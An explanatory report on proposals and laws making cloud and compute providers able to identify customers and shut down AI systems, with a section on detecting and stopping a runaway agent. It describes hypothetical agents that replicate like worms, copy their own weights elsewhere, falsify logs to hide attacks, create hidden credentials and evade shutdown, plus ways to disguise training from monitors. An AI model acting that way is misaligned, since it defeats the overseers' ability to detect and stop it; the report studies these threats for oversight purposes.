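# Cloud and compute providers as enforcement points for stopping AI systems

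## What did the 2023 and 2024 proposals ask compute providers to do?

A compute provider is a firm that owns or operates data centres and makes their processing power, or compute, available for artificial intelligence. A cloud provider is a compute provider that rents this power to customers. The most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and several organisations that build such models do not own the chips they use. The owner of the chips can therefore, in principle, cut off an AI system that its maker will not or cannot stop.

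In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft and a group of governance researchers proposed giving compute providers a formal duty to act as enforcement points. The first proposals called for checks on who rents the machines. Within months, the proposals also covered suspension, which means limiting or cutting off access to compute, temporarily or permanently.

### Who owns the machines

AI uses compute for training, which builds a model by passing very large amounts of data through it, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both happen in data centres full of AI accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

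Some of the heaviest users of AI chips own few of them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of that hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of companies that own very large numbers of chips. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

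Developers without data centres often get their compute through Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers and runs its own software on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The customer requests a certain number and type of chips and a network to link them. The provider's scheduling software assigns physical machines to the request, often as virtual servers that keep one customer's code and data separate from another's. The provider logs how many chips are running and for how long so that it can bill the customer. It does not normally look at the customer's code or data, but it can take the machines back at any time because it controls the building and the software that grants access.

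GPT-4, a 2023 model, shows how the roles are divided. OpenAI was the developer, the organisation that trains a model. Microsoft was the compute provider. Its paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) recounts that OpenAI's staff in San Francisco worked on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips, which Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa. A company that used GPT-4 in its own product was a deployer. The deployer can switch off its product and the developer can withdraw the model. If neither does, the provider can still shut off its machines.

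### Microsoft's loan from banking

Microsoft proposed an early version of this in its May 2023 blueprint. It asked governments to license the operators of data centres that run highly capable models, and to place a know-your-customer (KYC) duty on them. To combat money laundering and terrorist financing, banks must already verify who their customers are, assess how risky they are, and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft suggested that data-centre operators should likewise know who is using a model in sensitive settings, and that a regulator might receive reports of any use of compute big enough to look like a large training run.

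Brad Smith, the company's president, took the idea to the US Senate that September. *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023) called it "KY3C", for customer, cloud and content. Providers would know their customers, developers would run their models only on licensed clouds, and the public would be able to tell when AI had made the content they were seeing.

Microsoft's blueprint would also require data-centre operators to be able to intervene when AI controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a city's traffic. This would provide "a second and separate layer of protection" in case the safeguards inside the application fail. Smith compared it to the brake that Elisha Otis fitted to elevators, which catches the car if the cable breaks. The idea that a data-centre operator might halt an AI system therefore predates the research papers, although Microsoft applied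 it only to critical infrastructure, and Smith conceded that few AI systems yet had that kind of control.

### Egan and Heim: find out who is renting

A month after the Senate hearing, Egan and Heim (2023) developed the KYC idea into a detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese organisations could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no rule required American cloud providers to identify their customers. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited remote use of the controlled chips by actors in China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected American cloud firms and chipmakers to lose market share while China built its own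 capacity or found access elsewhere.

Egan and Heim preferred renting out computing power to exporting chips because rented access is reversible. A seller cannot recall a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can reduce or cut it off whenever the risks change. Egan and Heim thought the same control could support domestic AI safety rules as well as policy toward China.

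Their paper made four recommendations to the US government, the first of which was a compute threshold: a number of computing operations above which the scheme would apply. They wanted it to capture frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to leave everyone else alone. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into operations:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × share of peak actually achieved

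Heim and colleagues later estimated that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak performance. Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at the level of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. The threshold would have to change. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, while a society better able to cope with AI might safely raise it. The measure is also rough, because a developer's total compute includes experiments and may be two to four times what the final training run uses.

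Above the threshold, providers would have duties modelled on those of banks. They would establish the customer's legal identity and who ultimately owns or controls it (its beneficial owners), and check both against government registries. They would ask in general terms what the compute was for, keep records, and watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose. They would also report customers who fit certain profiles to the government. The profiles Egan and Heim suggested included organisations on US sanctions lists, customers whose funding was unclear, and anyone requesting far more compute than current leading models need.

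The remaining recommendations were for the US government. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would design the scheme with industry, run it and enforce it. American diplomats would seek matching rules abroad so that customers could not avoid the scheme by moving to a country with laxer rules. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers.

This scheme already provided for cutting customers off, but only for administrative failings, not because of what an AI model was doing. If a customer's needs were uncertain at the outset, the provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to complete the identity checks or lose access. The government could also direct a provider to "pause or cease" supply to anyone who violated the scheme.

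In one footnote, Egan and Heim exclude large-scale deployment, and with it most inference, from the paper's scope, though they allow that oversight of inference might become a policy tool later. In another, they imagine that the customer could be an AI model rather than a person or company. The model would behave like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and would seek more compute on which to replicate. Such a model would be an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. They propose ensuring that whoever rents compute is a legitimate legal entity. That might stop an agent from opening an account in its own right, but it would do much less against one that worked through a real company's account, with or without the company's knowledge.

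### Four roles for the provider

In March 2024, Heim, Fist, Egan and five co-authors published a paper that kept the identity check as part of a broader proposal, which gave compute providers four "governance capacities". The examples come from their paper. A workload is any computing task, such as training a model.

| Capacity | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects buildings, hardware and networks, and with them the models and data inside | Preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it has learned |
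| Record keeping | Collects and retains high-level data on customers and their use of compute | Helping investigators trace a harmful system to its developer |
| Verification | Actively checks identities, activities and customers' statements | Confirming that a deployed frontier model has the licence it needs |
| Enforcement | Restricts or ends a customer's or workload's access to compute | Refusing to run an unlicensed model |

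Providers already do much of the first two, security and record keeping. Heim and colleagues judge that providers' ordinary security is probably enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced, state-backed groups. Record keeping mostly means retaining data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance.

Verification takes more effort and judgement, because the provider has to compare what a customer says with what the provider's machines are doing. Under the proposal, the provider would report to government only when it had reasonable suspicion of a violation, instead of passing on all its measurements. According to the proposal, providers could probably recognise large training and inference workloads from data they already had, without reading anyone's code.

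### From detected violation to cut-off

The enforcement steps that Heim and colleagues describe would work roughly as follows. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a threshold. A developer rents a large cluster and declares that it will train several small models, each below the threshold. The provider checks the declaration against its records and finds that tens of thousands of chips have apparently been working on a single task for weeks. It asks the developer for an explanation, and meanwhile it may slow the job or reduce the chips available to it. If the explanation is unconvincing, the provider reports the developer to the regulator and may shut down the workload or close the account. Heim and colleagues wanted any such power to come with a process for appeal and correction.

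A provider could also act earlier, by withholding compute until the developer proves that it has given notice or obtained approval. It could also write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them without a regulator's involvement. Heim and colleagues distinguished verification from enforcement. A tip from law enforcement might justify a cut-off even if the provider had detected no violation, and a violation the provider did detect might lead to a fine instead of a cut-off.

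All of this concerns customers who break rules. The paper's section on enforcement never describes an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. That case appears in a table of examples, which says providers might disable systems whose activity is "undesirable, uncontrollable, or in violation of regulations" and uses a worm-like AI as the illustration. It comes up again briefly in the discussion of future US policy, which suggests that providers might need to pause runs when deployed models are "actively causing harm". The paper gives no detailed procedure for either situation, and does not specify who would decide that a system was uncontrollable or how quickly the provider would have to act.

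The paper's assessment of feasibility explains some of the reticence. It describes closing an account as highly feasible and already common practice. According to the paper, a provider in 2024 could not single out one dangerous model for shutdown without looking directly at the customer's code or data, though technical work might change that. A provider faced with a runaway system could have closed the account that hosted it, but this would also have shut down everything else the customer was running there.

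The US government would also need new legal powers to make providers halt training or deployment over safety violations. The paper proposes tying these powers to a wider regime of developer licences and risk assessments. Enforcement would also require formal rules on when a developer may lose access, communication channels between providers and regulators, and agreement on which of them makes which decisions.

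Even so, the proposal had broadened since October 2023. Egan and Heim had written mainly about training and the customer's legal identity, and customers who failed the checks would lose access. Their paper five months later, written with six co-authors, also covered deployment and included stopping a single workload or model. One reason may be Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed at the end of October 2023. It told the Department of Commerce to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. With identification on its way into federal rules, the next question was what a provider should do about a customer or system that failed the checks.

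### Banks and airlines

Both papers rely on the fact that governments already make private firms do regulatory work. Airlines must keep security plans and passenger records, verify passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations. Banks must identify customers and act against illicit flows of money. Heim and colleagues saw an advantage for compute, because far fewer firms can host frontier AI than can hold deposits. Egan and Heim made a similar point about cost. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, whereas a high compute threshold would affect only a few large companies.

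Egan and Heim also reported problems with the banking precedent. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also evaded the rules by splitting large transactions into several below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly try to divide a training run among accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues thought this would be hard at the frontier, because each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last. To stay under a threshold set just above current models, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and escape notice at all of them.

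The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bank can see the amount of a transfer and usually its destination, while a compute provider can see that chips are running but has to infer what they are being used for. Airlines have a list of grounds for refusing a passenger, but no one had written such a list for AI. International support was also less certain than it is for banking rules. Most governments want to suppress terrorist financing, but Heim and colleagues expected some to regulate AI lightly to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes.

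The most serious difference is that a bank is usually independent of the customer it checks, while a compute provider may not be. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and in 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, as Anthropic did to Amazon. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both profit from fast progress. They proposed outside scrutiny of the providers through spot checks, whistleblower schemes and perhaps licences, and suggested that antitrust law might restrain the closest partnerships. These remedies would give work back to the government inspectors, whose load the providers were supposed to reduce.

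### The limits the authors set

Heim and colleagues called their paper a conceptual model, meant to start a debate about which roles providers should accept, and largely left the international legal questions to others. They restricted their proposal to frontier AI, so it would miss small, dangerous models that need little compute. Egan and Heim had already pointed to specialised models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing much computing power.

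The paper's definition of a compute provider also excludes ready-made model services. A customer who sends questions to GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud rents no servers and chooses no software, so Microsoft does not count as that customer's compute provider. A footnote adds that the four capacities could still help if governments chose to regulate such services. This is a considerable omission for AI agents, since a deployer can build an agent on someone else's hosted model without renting a chip. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the firms that allocate training clusters also serve inference, so the same identity and record-keeping duties could in principle apply to inference. It also reports a counterargument, credited to Alexander, that capable open-weight models make the cloud a weaker chokepoint because anyone can download the weights and run them in many places.

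Heim and colleagues' definition includes compute that a company uses in-house, so that a technology firm cannot escape the rules by declaring that it has no customers. But a firm that supplies its own compute still has no separate provider that could shut it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates access control by cloud providers as deployable today, but notes that it cannot reach machines on a user's own premises and that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries. In-house compute may also soon become more common. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic, which has so far rented nearly all its chips, plans to set up its own data centres.

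## What have laws and bills required of compute providers?

US officials were already working on rules for cloud customers when the two research papers appeared. The Department of Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that August, and five senators introduced another bill in December. All three would have required providers to check who their customers were. The California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was the only one that would also have required providers to be able to shut down a customer's AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a 2026 House bill, directly addresses AI systems that escape control. It imposes duties on companies that operate models and sell access to them, so it probably doesn't cover firms that only rent out servers.

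### A rule about foreign hackers

Commerce's proposal began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. The order directed the department to make IaaS providers verify foreign customers' identities, and to give the Secretary of Commerce a way to restrict the hackers' accounts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the requirement to report foreign customers' large training runs if the model could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which rent American capacity and resell it.

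*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, would have implemented both orders. The bureau is part of Commerce and also runs export controls. The draft would have required every American IaaS provider to have a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and would verify the customer's identity. It would do the same for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control of the customer or at least 25% of its ownership. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify their programmes to Commerce every year.

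The rule did not apply to customers once the provider had established that they were American, a category that included anyone located in the United States. It also did not apply to the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

The AI provisions of the Commerce rule would apply when a provider knew, or had reason to believe, that a deal with a foreign person could lead to the training of a large model with hacking-related abilities. The provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training run would take, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected the model's weights. Commerce left the technical conditions, including any compute threshold, to later notices. The rule's definitions listed evading human control through deception as one of the abilities that made a model dangerous, but the rule would require only a report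 even for such a model.

The draft also contained several ways to cut someone off:

| What has gone wrong | Who acts | Who loses access | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider cannot establish a foreign customer's identity | The provider, under its own written procedure | The customer | The provider decides |
| A foreign reseller has no proper identity programme and does not fix the problem | The provider | The reseller | Within 30 days |
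| A foreign reseller fails to report large training runs, even after a warning | The provider | The reseller, until it gives adequate assurances | Once the provider learns that the failure continues |
| A foreign person, or a significant number of people in one foreign country, use American servers for cyberattacks | The Secretary of Commerce, through "special measures" | That person, or foreign customers in that country | No sooner than 180 days after the decision |

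Only the draft's special measures would have let the government close accounts because of how customers used them. To use these measures against a foreign person, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to find "a pattern of conduct" involving malicious cyber activity. The Secretary would consult the heads of other departments and the intelligence community, weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers, and publish a written determination. The resulting ban or restriction would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it.

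This procedure suits a campaign against a known hacking group or a country whose resellers shelter hackers, but it would be of little use against a malfunctioning AI agent. The rule would not apply if the agent ran on an American company's account. If it ran on a foreign customer's account and broke into other computers, its attacks might eventually count towards a pattern of conduct, but the provider would still have at least 180 days to act.

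Under an optional part of the draft, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity programme if it ran an approved scheme to deter abuse of its servers. The scheme had to detect and respond to warning signs, such as anomalous account activity. The listed responses included contacting the customer, monitoring the account and suspending it. Such a scheme might catch an agent that was attacking other systems, because it would cover behaviour as well as identity. But the provider could choose whether to run a scheme and how to respond, and the permitted responses included "no response".

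### The objections of April 2024

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024, and industry groups criticised nearly every point of the draft. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and domain registries, asked the department to withdraw it. One complaint was about the draft's scope, which covered any service, including free trials, that offers computing resources on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". Commerce said this included proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. The coalition feared that a broad reading would also cover blogging platforms and cloud storage.

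It also argued that a rule about foreigners would lead to identity checks on Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey of banks in which a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. That comparison probably overstates the gap, since banks review complicated corporate clients and the draft let providers fit their checks to the risk. Still, 20 minutes looks optimistic for a customer whose beneficial owners are spread over several countries.

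Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that hackers can evade the identity checks. To appear American, they use prepaid cards, internet telephone numbers and virtual private networks, and the most capable groups steal real customers' credentials. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, had already concluded in September 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American servers. An AI agent with stolen credentials would also pass the checks.

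Voci also rejected the comparison with banking on which Egan and Heim based their scheme. Banks verify customers under international standards that cloud companies lack. Providers outside the United States generally do not check identities, so customers who dislike the checks can switch to them. The Chamber expected trouble with European privacy regulators and lost sales in Europe. It wanted Commerce to drop the identity programme or narrow it sharply, put the AI provisions in their own rule, and rely on the abuse-deterrence schemes instead.

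Many of these objections are weaker against the original research proposal than against Commerce's draft. Egan and Heim proposed identity checks only above a very high compute threshold. Commerce set no threshold for its checks because they were meant to catch hackers, who may need only one cheap server. The draft therefore put the cost of an AI oversight scheme on thousands of small hosting businesses with no part in frontier AI.

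The draft relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The coalition also questioned whether the law allows Commerce to regulate dealings entirely among Americans, or the transmission of information. The same question would apply to using the law to make an American provider shut down an American developer's model.

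An agency normally answers such comments when it issues a final rule, but Commerce did not issue one. It had already made some concessions in the draft after a consultation in 2021. For example, it dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and let each provider design its own programme.

### What is left of the rule

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training reports and for the duties concerning foreign resellers. Order 13984, which he had issued in 2021, remained in place. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the emergency underlying that order for another year from 1 April 2026. The notice lists Order 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked.

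Commerce could therefore still finalise the identity checks on foreign customers and the special measures. Until it does, providers have no obligations under either part, because Order 13984 requires the department to write regulations but does not itself bind cloud companies. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since.

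### Chips rented from abroad

Later federal efforts returned to the concern about China that Egan and Heim had started from. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of AI chips worldwide. One of its aims was to limit China's access to computing power through data centres in other countries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. The Trump administration decided to rescind parts of the rule and write something simpler. The Commerce Department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

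The US Commerce Department does not treat cloud services as exports, which leaves a gap in export controls when customers rent controlled chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would address this gap by letting Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish providers that supply it without a licence. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had its own version, S. 3519. The bill had not yet become law in late June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

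The bill would give the government some power to suspend access. If Commerce refused or revoked a licence, the provider would have to stop serving that customer. This power would depend on the customer's identity and location. A licensed customer's AI system could do a great deal of damage without giving Commerce grounds to act under the bill, and the bill would not cover American customers' systems at all.

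### California's shutdown duty

California's Senate Bill 1047 covered compute providers' American customers and required a means of stopping their models. Most of the bill concerned developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. A separate section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, which the bill defined as networked machines with a combined capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

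The operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator would need written procedures to identify the customer, learn its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It would also have to keep records for seven years and be able to promptly and fully shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

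The words "or operate" extended the duty to finished models running on rented machines, which is the situation of an AI agent that has started to misbehave. Many proposals for overseeing compute cover only training. The duty also applied regardless of a customer's nationality. The bill required operators to be able to carry out a shutdown but did not explain when they should do so. It named no official who could order one and set no standard of evidence, so an operator with a suspicious customer would have had to rely on its contract, its own judgement or a court order. The shutdown would also have applied to the customer's resources as a whole, much like the account closures that Heim and colleagues thought feasible in 2024.

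Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to the whole bill, not the cluster section in particular, because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. A year later, California enacted a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which put safety and reporting duties on developers but no shutdown duty on cluster operators.

### The Senate's version

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an AI safety office in the Department of Commerce to review models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations before their release. Infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers and sellers of advanced chips would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. These standards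 would have covered the customer's name, IP address, beneficial owners and place of use. They would also have required providers to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. Owners of very large data centres would have had to report the centres' locations.

The bill gave the power to stop AI models to the new office, not to compute providers. After a review of up to 90 days, the office could have prohibited the deployment of a model that posed insufficiently controlled biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The bill defined deployment as a developer releasing a model or giving outsiders access to it. A cloud company hosting the banned model would not have been deploying it, and the bill did not require the company to switch it off. The office would have acted before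 release, so the ban was not designed for a model that passed its review and went wrong later. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### Shutdown orders in 2026

On 12 June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. The federal government went directly to the developer, though in principle it could have sought the same result through Anthropic's cloud providers.

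Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give orders of this kind a basis in statute. It followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill places duties on a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The bill excludes systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

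Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend specific accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. They would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department would also consider requiring milder responses to a credible risk, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Together, these measures are more graduated than the full shutdown in California's bill.

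The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order any proportionate action once an incident had occurred. The definition of an incident fits a runaway agent well. It covers a system that interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. It also covers unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

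Under an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in effect in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company may also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

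Whether the bill binds a compute provider depends on what the provider sells. A cloud company that offers a large AI model as a ready-made service would probably meet the tests if its revenue from the model was high enough. Heim and colleagues excluded this kind of service from their definition of a compute provider. A company that rents bare servers to a developer probably would not meet the tests, because the developer operates the model and makes it available to the public. The Secretary must update the definition of a covered company by rule every year, and could perhaps use that power to cover more hosts.

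The difference would matter if a model's weights ended up on someone else's machines. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so it covers the first step of such an escape. If an agent then copied the weights to servers it had rented from a small hosting company, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to shut down the original, but the developer would have no control over the copy. The hosting company could shut the copy down, but the Secretary would have no power under the bill to order it to do so unless the company earned $500 million a year from AI.

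## Could a compute provider find and stop a misbehaving AI agent?

To stop a misbehaving AI agent, a compute provider would have to notice the problem, find the machines involved and cut them off. Providers can quickly cut off machines they own. Noticing the problem is much harder, because a provider's data shows how heavily the chips are used but little about what the software is doing. In two well-documented incidents in 2026, the developer or the victim raised the alarm, not a compute provider.

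### What the hardware reveals

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers in late 2023 and early 2024 about the data they collect. Billing records show each customer's chip use and are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also track power consumption and the traffic between servers for maintenance, and some measure how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can distort these readings, but usually only by slowing down its own work.

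This data supports two kinds of estimate. Workload classification identifies the type of task. A large training run in 2024, for example, would keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would communicate with each other in regular patterns and exchange little traffic with the internet. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used, either from billed chip-hours or, more precisely, from measurements of chip activity, memory traffic or power. This total is an upper limit on the operations used by any single task, because the customer may have divided the chips among several tasks.

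Neither estimate shows which model is running, what instructions it has received or what it is producing. Providers normally look at a customer's code and data only with permission, to keep their systems working, or when legally compelled. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" might provide some of the missing information. Some chips have a sealed area in which a customer can prove one fact about its workload, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. But the customer has to cooperate and know what to prove, so the method would do little about an agent whose deployer had not noticed it misbehaving.

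Software has become better at classifying workloads. Heim and colleagues cited earlier research in which software told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, and warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including temperature, power draw and memory use. Across nine chip models, their software separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other workloads as training, which would mean about 300 false alarms per 10,000.

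They also tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference. The software averaged 92.2% accuracy against disguises it had not seen before, but accuracy fell as low as 43% on the hardest cases.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software sorted work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Training stands out because power dips briefly each time it updates the model's weights. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The one hardest to detect escaped detection in many recordings, but checking for the power dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%. Such a sensor would be most useful to a regulator that did not trust the data centre's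 own readings, although nobody has yet shown that the method works across a whole cluster.

These tests concern hidden training, whereas a finished agent runs on inference. Both programs could correctly label a misbehaving agent "inference", but they would give a customer-service chatbot the same label. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that most hardware-level mechanisms target training and that researchers had not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

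Ordinary security monitoring is more promising. Providers already look for fraud and abuse, and they meter the data that enters and leaves their networks. An agent that attacked other computers from a rented server might look much like a human hacker doing the same. One that moved money or copied files through valid accounts would be harder to spot.

### Why a compute threshold misses an agent

Suppose that a chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A developer with 30,000 such chips gets:

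30,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. Heim and colleagues estimated about twice as many chips for a similar period, but that makes little difference to the comparison with an agent. An agent running on eight of the same chips for a year (about 31.5 million seconds) uses:

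8 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> operations

This is a thousandth of the threshold, so the agent would need about a thousand years to reach it. Even a group of agents using 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. Lowering the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> would flag the agent, but it would also flag every ordinary business that kept eight chips busy for a year.

The agent may not need any AI chips from the provider whose machines it misuses. Its model can run in one company's data centre and send commands to an ordinary server rented elsewhere. That server's owner would see a small customer running some code.

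### Finding the right machines

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, considered how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. Robert Trager, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues. The newer paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

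| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
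| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is itself compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operators | One missed connection may keep it online, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

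The cloud provider is on rung 2 of the ladder and the data-centre operator is on rung 4, so a large cloud company that owns its buildings could act on both. Neither role appears on rung 1, which is consistent with the limits of the hardware data. The developer and the deployer, who can see what the model is being asked to do, are responsible for detection.

The paper illustrates these failures with an imaginary case. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, which leases space and power to many customers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing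 wrong. The original developer cannot switch the agent off because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted model or the machines.

An identity check would not help here, since the customer is a real company that pays its bills. If a hospital traced the attack to the data centre, the operator could probably work out which customer was using the equipment. But the customer would check its logs, which had been falsified, and insist that nothing was wrong. The operator would then have to decide whether to believe the hospital or its paying customer. If it refused to act, the authorities would have to go to court.

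Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites where an agent could run to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than training clusters. They also limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they think shutting it down is unlikely to work.

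### From one chip to a whole data centre

A provider that has found the right machines can choose how much to shut down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes narrow and broad options at each level of an AI system. On the network, a company can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In the data centre, it can disconnect a single chip or the entire site. Revoking one of the agent's credentials, as on rung 2 of the ladder, is narrower still.

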